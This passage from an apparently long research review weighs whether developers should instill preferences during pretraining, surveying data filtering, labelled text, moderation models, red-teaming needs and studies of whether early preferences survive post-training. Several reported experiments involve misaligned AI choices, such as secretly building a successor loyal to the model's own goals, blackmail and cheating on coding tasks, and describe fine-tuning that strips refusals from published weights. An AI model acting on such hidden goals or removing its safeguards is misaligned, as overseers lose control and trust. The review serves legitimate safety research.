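For the 100-billion-parameter model in the example, even an 8-billion-parameter scorer would add less than 3 per cent. A developer can also reuse the labels for every later model trained on the same corpus. The drawback of a very small scorer is its error rate. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), a 149-million-parameter classifier built to find harmful web pages reached an F1 score of 85 per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that are harmful with the share of harmful pages that get flagged. If both shares were 85 per cent, about one flag in seven would be wrong and the classifier would miss about one harmful page in seven. A larger language model supplied the answers used to grade the classifier, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

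The table also leaves out everything that follows pretraining. The developer has to repeat post-training and safety testing after any change to the base model, even if only the last 1 per cent of pretraining is rerun, so partial reruns save less than they appear to.

The example's 9 × 10²⁴ operations are fairly modest by current standards. They fall just below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on developers (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Companies rarely publish such figures, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that this includes post-training. Repeating the last tenth of a pretraining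 run of 10²⁶ operations would by itself reach the European threshold. Scoring would take no more compute if the corpus stayed the same size, so the gap between labelling and retraining widens as models grow.

Better training methods could narrow it again. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, which means a developer can replace an old base model with an equally good one for less each year. The premise about cost therefore weakens for developers who don't need a more capable model. Developers at the frontier are more likely to spend the savings on a stronger model, so a full rerun stays expensive for them.

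A developer whose labels have gone out of date doesn't have to rerun any training, however. The base model still contains roughly what a neutral one would, especially if its training ended with an unmarked phase, so the developer can ignore the old labels and add the new rule in post-training, as it would have done with a neutral base model. The loss is then the cost of the scoring, any reduction in the model's ability caused by the labels, and the early control that the old rule provided. This is much smaller than the loss assumed in the flexibility argument, as long as real models come close to the ideal one, which remains to be tested at scale.

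## Whether moderation, red-teaming and research need a model fluent in harmful text

A developer can ignore an outdated label more easily than make up for text the model never saw. Defenders of flexibility say such gaps would harm content moderation, red-teaming and research. Meta gave hate-speech classification as one reason for leaving Llama 2's training text mostly unfiltered.

The claim that moderation, red-teaming and research need a model fluent in harmful text conflates three properties. The model may have been trained on a lot of harmful text, it may write such text on request, and it may be a base model. Filtering the training data removes the first property, refusal training removes the second, and any post-training removes the third. A job that needs only the first is a reason to keep harmful text in the corpus, but not to keep preferences out of pretraining.

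### What filtering does to detection

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to remove the more toxic documents from C4, a public collection of web pages, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest of their three filters kept 22 per cent of the documents. They also built a small toxicity detector that used a model's internal activity. Its F1 score was 0.78 with the standard model, trained without this filtering, and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. They call this a modest drop, which seems fair, although the standard model's training data already lacked some toxic text because the makers of C4 had removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities.

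The filtered model lost much more of its fluency. On the most toxic documents, it gave each token, on average, about 40 per cent of the probability the standard model gave, compared with about 84 per cent on the least toxic documents. General weakness doesn't explain the difference, because a standard model less than a third of the size was slightly worse than the filtered model on clean text but much better on toxic text. A model can therefore become poor at writing insults but still be fairly good at spotting them.

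Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found the same pattern with a wider range of filters. They pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text, fine-tuned each on public collections of offensive and hateful language, and tested how well it recognised new examples. They also measured how often the models wrote toxic text themselves. For C4, the results relative to a model trained on the full dataset were:

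| Perspective filter | Text kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic documents (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Remove documents above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove documents above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Remove documents above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Remove documents above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Remove documents above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

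The strictest filter applied to the Pile reduced detection by only 2.7 per cent. The smaller corpus doesn't seem to be the cause, because a filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4 and improved detection by 1.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on the detection task didn't repair the loss, but the loss stays below 2 per cent until the filter removes well over a quarter of the corpus.

The average understates the drop on difficult cases. With the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, but on the fourth round of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately tricky hate speech, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. People trying to get abuse past a moderator also make it hard to detect, so the DynaHate result may better indicate what a heavily filtered moderator would miss.

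Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers protect a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and reduce its toxic output afterwards. They even recommend that anyone building a toxicity detector remove the least toxic text. Their experiments support this advice against heavy filtering. They did not test labelled text, so whether developers should label the text they keep remains an open question.

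### Whose text the filters remove

Filtering also harms a model's performance more on some subjects and ways of writing than on others. Welbl and colleagues' standard model predicted sentences about male and female film actors almost equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for sentences about the women. It also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans.

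Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, offer a possible reason for the first of these results. They ran seven filters over web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. They did not test detection, for which they cite Longpre and colleagues. The list of obscene words used to build C4 removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. Among Western women, the occupation that filters removed most often was pornographic actor. When Perspective was set to remove only text it rated very likely to be toxic, the gap almost disappeared, at 0.13 per cent for women and 0.11 per cent for men.

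The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. The obscenity list mostly matched sexual words, while a second list mainly caught terms linked to racism and misogyny. Of the sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged, another flagged only 36 per cent. Two developers could both truthfully say that they had removed toxic text and still end up with moderation models that miss different things. Quality filters removed little of the harmful text. One that favoured text resembling Wikipedia discarded 15 per cent of the sentences but kept at least nine-tenths of those that the other filters flagged as harmful. This may help explain why quality filtering didn't hurt detection in the earlier experiments.

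More careful filters might do less damage. *Towards Safer Pretraining* sorts harmful web pages by intent into "topical" and "toxic". A developer who removed only the toxic pages could keep much of the writing about abuse while discarding most of the abuse. That might be enough to teach a model to recognise hate speech, but we can't tell from filters that rely on a single toxicity score.

### Labelled text and detection

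Labelling should avoid the loss altogether because the text stays in the corpus. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this with four questions about social media posts, such as whether a post was offensive and whether it targeted a group or an individual. They put 32 worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

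Averaged over four models, filtering raised AUC by 2.5 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for labels in plain English and 1.4 per cent for numerical labels. The filter replaced only about 4 per cent of the passages with harmless ones, so the model still trained on the same amount of text. But in the run with 8.3 billion parameters, labelling produced a slightly larger gain than filtering, 12.7 per cent against 11.5 per cent.

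When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8 per cent, although the filter had taken out only 2.5 per cent of the documents. Longpre and colleagues had removed about the same share of C4, and detection fell by 0.7 per cent. The larger drop is weak evidence that filtering greatly harms detection, because it comes from a single model of 357 million parameters working from examples in a prompt, and small models are often erratic at this.

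These experiments give no sign that labelling the training text makes a model worse at detecting harmful text, which is enough to answer the objection that a model with early preferences must be a poor moderator. They don't show that training on labelled text produces a better moderator than training on unlabelled text.

### How developers build moderation models

A moderation model checks whether a message or an AI system's answer breaks a rule. Several recent ones are language models that take the rule as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, which interpret a policy the customer supplies and output their reasoning. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models, which were already finished reasoning models with safety training.

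Moderation does not seem to need a base model, or even a model willing to write abuse. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* states that safety-tuned models "excel at content moderation" when they have clear policies. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but there is some evidence for it. TechInformed reports that the two gpt-oss-safeguard models beat OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking on an internal test that applied several policies at once. It also reports that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

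NVIDIA's moderation model is much smaller. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to check text and images in 12 languages. On tests that required it to apply a given policy, it averaged an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. On standard tests of harmful prompts it scored 0.85, a little below the 0.89 of Qwen3Guard, which specializes in text. Stranisci and Hardmeier point out that Google's report on an earlier Gemma model describes filtering unsafe text from the pretraining data. If Google did the same for Gemma 3, a filtered base was good enough for a competitive moderator, though an unfiltered one might have been better.

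A moderation model that takes the policy as input is flexible without depending on the base model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the example of a bank that wants to catch data leaks and fraudulent advice, and a creative-writing site that wants to allow political content. Both can use the same model, each with its own banned categories and sensitivity setting, and can change these with every request. Operators can set the toxicity threshold in a configuration file, whereas conditional training fixes it in the weights.

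Making a model follow an unfamiliar policy takes some training. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a moderator that receives a varying number of policies with each request and has to apply ones it never met in training. The model in *SingGuard* (2026) also saves time by giving a quick verdict and reasoning through the policy only if its confidence is low. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several moderators on the rules of the social network Bluesky. The researchers gave one, Shieldstral, which had been fine-tuned to handle changing policies, the whole policy and asked it ten separate questions about each post, one for each kind of harm. Another moderator applied its own built-in policy unless the researchers overrode it.

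Built-in preferences can still interfere with moderation. According to *LPG* (2026), moderators that reason freely tend to skim the customer's policy and fall back on ideas of safety from their earlier training, which are not enough for user-defined rules. This is probably the best argument for a neutral starting point in moderation. A model that has learned to treat all insults as bad might flag banter that a gaming site allows. But *LPG* addresses this by making the moderator reason in fixed steps, without changing the base model. The moderator first considers what the user intended, then which of the supplied rules apply, and only then the verdict. *LPG* also doesn't separate preferences learned in pretraining from those learned afterwards, and an assistant's usual safety training could produce the same habit.

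Moderation needs a model that will write harmful text at one stage, the preparation of training data. Singh and colleagues used synthetic text for harms that are rare, legally restricted or unsafe for human annotators to write about, and for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A model that refuses every request for such text can't supply these examples. But the moderator can be a different model from the one that writes them, so it doesn't need to produce harmful text itself.

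### More toxic text and better control

A stronger argument for keeping harmful text is that it makes a model easier to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the observation that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so the concepts overlap. If each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ in the network's internal activity, with length 1, they measure its entanglement as

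Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 0 would mean that a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, so the developer could change that concept without disturbing any of them. An entanglement of 1 would mean that its direction lies along the same line as another concept's, so changing one would change both.

Li and colleagues first trained tiny networks on artificial sequences, with twelve concepts to fit into four dimensions. Concepts that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of them lowered their entanglement towards the average, about 0.8. Toxicity is rare in a clean corpus such as C4, so the researchers expected a model trained on one to entangle the direction for toxicity with unrelated concepts, and expected more toxic text to separate it.

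To test this on real text, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute, on a fixed amount of C4 and a varying amount of 4chan. The 4chan share ran from 0 to 25 per cent in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice. They fitted a simple classifier to the activity of each attention head, one of the small units that carry information between positions in the text, to tell toxic from harmless statements. The classifiers were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model with 25 per cent 4chan than in the model with none. The difference is small, but the most accurate heads, which a developer would use to control the model, improved too.

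Steering, the control method, shifts the activity of chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at different strengths and also tried preference training. The table gives the average toxicity of the output on two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means the model is worse at predicting language in general.

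| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

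Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering applied to both, it was much less toxic than the clean model, and its general ability had barely suffered. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxic output but badly damaged the model's language. Preference training produced the same pattern, and that result matters more in practice because developers routinely use preference training. It gives some support to Meta's remark that less filtered models needed fewer examples in safety tuning. Supervised fine-tuning showed only a small effect in the same direction.

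The steered models did best with 10 per cent 4chan text and got worse with more. Li and colleagues warn that this figure is specific to their small models and that developers would have to find their own. The models with 4chan text also trained on more text, which may account for some of the difference. In a test against automated attacks, with strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 38.5 per cent of 200 harmful requests for the 4chan model and 46 per cent for the clean one, a gap of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

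The experiment supports keeping toxic text, but it doesn't decide between a neutral base model and a labelled one, since both can read exactly the same 4chan posts. Labels might even help with the part that Li and colleagues think matters. A conditional model has to predict whether the next sentence will be "good" or "bad", which gives it a direct reason to represent toxicity clearly. (Nobody has to believe this without a test, but it is at least as plausible as the opposite.)

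Li and colleagues did test models trained with the NVIDIA group's two kinds of label, and these did worse than the steered 4chan model. The version with labels in plain English scored 19.0 on ToxiGen with a loss of 2.73. On RealToxicityPrompts it scored 30.1, hardly better than the ordinary clean model's 31.2, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had reported that the same labels cut the probability of toxic output by more than half. The labels may have helped so little because the training data contained little toxic text to label. Welbl and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective rates only 0.6 per cent of C4 documents as toxic, against about 4 per cent of passages in the NVIDIA corpus. Li and colleagues don't say whether the labelled models also trained on 4chan. Comparing two models trained on the same mixture of C4 and 4chan, one with labels and one without, and then given the same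 post-training, would settle the matter.

### What red-teamers need

In red-teaming, a model can be the target, write the attacks or judge the target's answers. Judging is a form of moderation and needs the same abilities.

A model that writes red-teaming prompts has to produce many provocative ones without refusing, but it doesn't have to be a base model. Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT. A base model would often have been harder to use because it doesn't follow instructions.

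Testers may want two versions of the target model. One is the product as users will get it, refusals included, so that testers can measure how often its safeguards fail. The other has few or no refusals, because refusals hide what a model can do, and that ability matters if someone later steals the weights or gets past the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused almost all of OpenAI's advanced security requests, but not because it lacked the skill.

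A base model is a poor substitute for that second version. It seldom refuses, but it also lacks much of what reinforcement learning adds, such as the ability to work through a long task with tools. A tester who relied on it could badly underestimate what the finished model can do. Testers would learn more from a model that has been through all the capability training and then had its refusals reduced. A developer can make one from an existing assistant, as OpenAI did with its security models.

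Early preferences could make it harder to train a model to produce harmful text for moderation, red-teaming or research if those preferences resist later training. The same resistance would protect a published model against people who want to strip out its safeguards, so a developer can't fully have both easy retraining and this protection. Labeling the pretraining data reduces the conflict, because a developer who keeps the "bad" token can use it to make the model produce harmful text for testing. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label would do the same for anyone who used it.

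Filtering affects red-teaming differently. If a developer has removed text about weapons, for example, and a test finds little ability, the result may reflect a real lack of ability rather than refusals. Testers would then want to know how quickly someone could teach the model the missing material, which they couldn't learn by testing a version that refuses less.

### Who gets models without refusals

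The developer always has access to models fluent in harmful text, because it holds the base model and every intermediate version and can train a more permissive one when it needs to. Outsiders have only the access the developer allows.

OpenAI, for example, offers approved security defenders two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In its changelog, it recommends that defenders start with Blue for most of their work. Blue's models include GPT-5.6 Sol, with its refusals in place. So OpenAI expects only a minority of even professional defenders to need a model without refusals.

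Published weights are the third route, because anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away without permission. This is an advantage of open models for red-teamers outside the large companies, but it comes from having the weights and would remain even if the developer had labelled the pretraining text.

### What researchers need

Different research projects need different models. Researchers who study how refusals work need an assistant that refuses, and preferably access to its internal activity. Those who study the effects of post-training also need the base model for comparison. The base model does not have to be free of preferences in either case, although it helps if the developer has documented them.

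Studies of pretraining itself need more than a neutral base model from a company, because that model's training corpus is already fixed. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, and Li and colleagues trained two models on each of their six data mixtures. Both groups had to control what went into the corpus, so they needed the data, the training code and enough computing power.

The best case for a neutral model comes from research that uses a language model to imitate people. A social scientist who simulates an online argument wants participants who are as rude as real ones, and in roughly the right proportion. A heavily filtered model can't simulate them, and an assistant trained to be polite may refuse to. Li and colleagues mention that removing unpleasant text could have unintended consequences for role-play and simulated societies. An ordinary base model is well suited to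 this work. A conditional model that writes its own labels could in principle do it too, but researchers would first have to check that it gets the proportions right.

### Whether customers can still get a base model

A base model's flexibility is directly useful only to people who can get access to the model. OpenAI long sold access to two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, as replacements for the original GPT-3 base models. On its *babbage-002* page, OpenAI states that they were not trained to follow instructions and advises most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. Babbage-002's knowledge ends in September 2021.

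Even these two base models have probably been retired. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed customers' fine-tuned versions of both for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and under the rule on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, fine-tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. The replacements OpenAI recommends in its recent notices, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, are finished products.

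Developers who publish weights often give outsiders more access to base models. Meta released base versions of Llama 2, and the Allen Institute publishes the base models of its Olmo 3 family together with the data. Fixing a preference in pretraining would therefore constrain far more people if these developers did it than if OpenAI did. When a company sells only finished assistants, only its own staff can start again from a neutral base. Its customers get whatever flexibility the company builds into post-training, policies and access rules.

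## Whether preferences learned in pretraining outlast post-training

A developer who returns to the base model still has to replace its old preferences through new training. If post-training erases preferences learned in pretraining, instilling them is wasted effort, but the developer remains as free as before. If they last, their durability makes them worth instilling but also makes it harder for the developer to change course. Evidence that they last therefore supports the flexibility argument and weakens the view that post-training is enough, while evidence that post-training erases them does the opposite.

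A preference learned in pretraining could survive unrelated later training, such as on maths or chemistry, and still be replaced when a developer deliberately trains for a different one. That would suit most developers, though it wouldn't protect published weights from deliberate retraining. Most of the experiments below measure whether preferences survive training that has some other aim, so they provide much less evidence about deliberate replacement.

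Most of these studies also add documents or comments to the training text rather than conditioning on scores. They still help to answer the general question of whether early training affects a finished assistant. They are weaker evidence about control tokens, which depend on the link between each label and its kind of text surviving post-training. The 2023 comparison of early and late labels can't fill this gap because its models were never turned into assistants.

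### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model was also trained on their synthetic documents about AI systems that make the right choice, and another on documents about AI systems that make the wrong one. The test had 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

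Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option on 45 per cent of the matched questions, and the model trained with the good documents chose it on 9 per cent. On the textbook questions the rates were 40 and 6 per cent, so the second model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

Both models then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructions at the start of a conversation described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other model. Without those instructions, the figures were 35 and 13 per cent. That gap of 22 points is still large, though it had shrunk from 36.

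This is good evidence that early preferences can last, but weaker evidence that post-training could not have produced the same result. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suspect it explains why post-training made the model with the good documents slightly worse. They also tested some finished models from other developers. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which had none of these documents but far more training overall, chose the misaligned option 15 per cent of the time without the helpful instructions. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, chose it 8 per cent of the time with those instructions, so ordinary training can evidently achieve about the same result.

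Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents went in:

| When the model read the documents | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with the helpful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
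| A short stage after midtraining | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The paper describes the short final stage as the last 1 per cent of base-model training, although its token counts put it closer to 0.2 per cent. Adding synthetic documents only in this stage worked almost as well as adding them throughout training, with less than a tenth of the synthetic text. This helps a developer who expects the rules to change, because repeating the end of training takes much less compute than repeating all of it. It is harder to explain why adding the documents only in midtraining did worse than both. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so there was only one per condition, and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

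Training on the documents lowered general ability. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 per cent to 45 for the model trained on them throughout, and to 47 for the two trained on them late. The model trained on them throughout lost 11 points on a test of school science and 11 on one of physical common sense, but its ability to follow instructions changed little. Some of the decline may come from the reshuffled order of the training data.

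The effect also depended on the kind of document. Tice and colleagues tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of Huckleberry Finn in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The stories had a much smaller effect than the documents written around the test scenarios. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be mainly because those documents resembled the test questions. If so, part of what survived post-training is knowledge of how to answer a certain type of question, rather than a general disposition to behave well.

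### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a more capable system, a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning problems. The first author, Tomek Korbak, also led the 2023 work on conditional training, so the disappointing results do not come from an opponent of teaching preferences early.

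On the scenario questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still on the textbook questions. The researchers then ran seven tests in ordinary chat, including tests of compliance with the Model Spec, deception and willingness to blackmail. On five of them, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and the one trained on documents about badly behaved ones scored about the same. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on the bad examples did better.

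Both of these models also did at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI alignment made the subject more prominent to the model, whichever way the stories ended. On agentic tasks, such as coding tasks that could be completed only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Scores on most of the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, which affected them more than the choice of documents did.

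OpenAI left safety training out of the experiment to isolate the effect of the documents, which also made the setup less like a real product. Safety training might have erased what remained of the early preference, or it might have strengthened it. OpenAI also tested only one kind of document, inserted at one point in training. It suggests that demonstrations of good behaviour or explanations of a model's specification might generalise better, and that documents introduced earlier might survive reinforcement learning better.

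The result is evidence against one simple, low-resource method, but some of what a model learns before post-training may still last. The result is also a reason not to judge persistence by multiple-choice questions that resemble the training documents.

### Reflections from the first token

In the 2023 comparison, earlier feedback also meant more feedback. Minder and colleagues largely separated timing from amount. Their early model was trained on documents with first-person reflections throughout pretraining. Their late model was first trained on the same documents without the reflections, then was given the documents again in midtraining with the reflections added, and at that stage learned only from the reflections. Both models therefore learned from exactly the same text. Another model had the reflections at both stages.

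All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning. In one test, they had to choose which of four answers complied with the written list of values behind the reflections. Another test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients can still get the drug.

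The early model beat the late one on the dilemmas by about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by about 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Its lead on the hardest questions about the list of values grew from about 7 points to 14. The larger early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest in the dilemmas, while the late and ordinary models favoured learning and creativity.

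If early preferences gain strength as models grow, experiments on small models understate them. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model was also trained on more text, so it's unclear which mattered. The researchers also read the models' choices from the probability of each printed option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

The early start brought no such advantage against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Reflections in midtraining alone worked as well as the early start, or slightly better, at both sizes.

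The early model's lead on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues had rewritten the answers in their fine-tuning data in the same reflective voice as the comments in pretraining. When they used the original answers instead, the lead did not appear. They call the missing step persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character in the pretraining data. The OpenAI experiment had no such step, which may partly explain why its documents had so little effect.

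This might reassure a developer worried about flexibility, since post-training that doesn't match the old character seems to leave much of that character unused. In another, less reassuring experiment, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the list of values, then tested the model on prompts that called for that article. The early model still cited the missing articles, on average, 21 per cent as often as it did after full fine-tuning. The ordinary model never cited them. So if a company dropped an article from its constitution and only deleted it from the post-training data, its assistant might still cite the article occasionally.

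Minder and colleagues tested whether later training would remove the early values. They varied the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60 per cent, and the early models had better values at every share. This is evidence against the view that post-training is enough, although every version used the same number of examples and none used reinforcement learning. When they trained the finished models further on 60,000 chemistry lessons, every model's values got worse, but the early models' values were still better than the others'.

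Refusals were far more fragile. After the chemistry training, the success rate of simple harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and starting safety training earlier gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. The researchers say it is still an open problem whether preferences learned in pretraining survive reinforcement learning.

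### Verdicts after each passage

Li, Tang and colleagues (*Beyond Safe Data*, 2026) used labels closer to the score labels of conditional training. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. They put the label directly after the passage, adding the type of harm if it was unsafe. They also ended the text after an unsafe label, so that the model would learn to stop there. Because the label comes after the passage, rather than before it like a control token, the model learns to classify what it has just read or written.

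A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts about whether answers were safe, in both pretraining and post-training, recognised 91 per cent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 per cent for one given the verdicts only in post-training. It also raised slightly more false alarms, as 95 per cent of its unsafe verdicts were correct, compared with 98 per cent for the other model.

Both models still checked themselves after fine-tuning on school maths. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the model that had learned this habit only in post-training soon lost it. The other model complied with only 7 per cent of harmful requests, compared with more than 75 per cent for an ordinary safety-trained model.

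However, this robustness depended partly on two aids. The researchers assumed that a company controls the fine-tuning, so they mixed in about 30 of the original examples and adjusted the chat format to make the model begin with a verdict. When they removed both aids, compliance rose from zero to 21 per cent after fine-tuning on maths and from 7 to 79.5 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, so the early habit gave published models little protection against a determined user.

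The same group built an artificial medical world to test whether careful filtering would have been enough. They decided which drugs caused which effects and wrote all the training text from those rules. One model was trained on text saying that drug B leads to heart failure, but on none that answered how to cause heart failure. It could still reverse the fact, and after harmless fine-tuning it answered 43 per cent of such requests, compared with 2 per cent for a model trained on the same facts with verdicts. So a harmful ability can emerge from safe text, and a preference created only by leaving out bad examples may not survive later training.

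The early model classified unsafe answers better at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but its lead shrank as the models grew. Minder and colleagues found the opposite on moral dilemmas. One explanation is that recognising unsafe text is a skill that larger models can learn from fewer examples, while post-training seldom directly teaches how to rank values in a dilemma. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that developers of larger models might need verdicts only in a later part of the corpus.

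### What a model reads last

Another experiment, reported in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), found that the last 500 million tokens before post-training can matter a good deal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model already trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text included harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then had the same fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests, followed by preference training meant to make them more helpful.

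After fine-tuning, the copies looked almost the same. The researchers then measured how much of its refusal each one lost in the next stage:

E = R(after fine-tuning) − R(after the next stage)

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. The copy that had last read web pages lost 32 points, and the copy that had last read safety text lost 24. Reinforcement learning on a harmless problem, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, gave a similar result. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the first lost 17 points of refusal and the second lost 6.

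A developer who tested these models right after fine-tuning would have seen no benefit from the safety text. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for knowledge of music. Models pretrained with some music data did about as well after music training as models pretrained without it, but they often retained much more of their music knowledge after a further round of instruction training. Knowledge of music isn't a preference, but the result suggests that tests at the end of post-training can miss an advantage that appears only after further training.

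The order of the text made a large difference. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. The refusal rate fell by an average of 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 36 points in the copy trained on it first, where the ordinary web text that followed weakened the protection.

Safety text had less effect when the model had already seen more text. In their measurements on the full test sets, 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal in a model that had already seen 49 billion tokens, about 3 points after 504 billion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and half a point after 4 trillion. At the earliest point, 5 million tokens of safety text had almost no effect. The effect depended on the amount of safety text relative to everything before it, and became clear at around 0.1 per cent.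 For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 15 billion tokens, nearly 70 times as much distinct safety text as Lu and colleagues had.

The model trained on the safety text also refused more harmless borderline requests and lost about 0.9 points of general ability. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The tendency to refuse had lasted, but there was little sign that the model had become better at judging when to refuse.

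### Springing back to pretraining

The best-known explanation of why early lessons might last is older than these experiments. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models are elastic: after post-training, further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. When new training disturbs a model that has learned from several datasets, its fit to dataset i gets worse by an amount ΔDᵢ that depends on the dataset's size |Dᵢ|:

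|D₁| × ΔD₁ ≈ |D₂| × ΔD₂

This rule also describes springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 140 times as many tokens as its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Taken at face value, the rule implies that a small disturbance would damage what the model learned in those later stages about 140 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

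To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on a much smaller number of unsafe ones. During the unsafe training, safety declined faster at first in models that had trained on more safe answers, then levelled off. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

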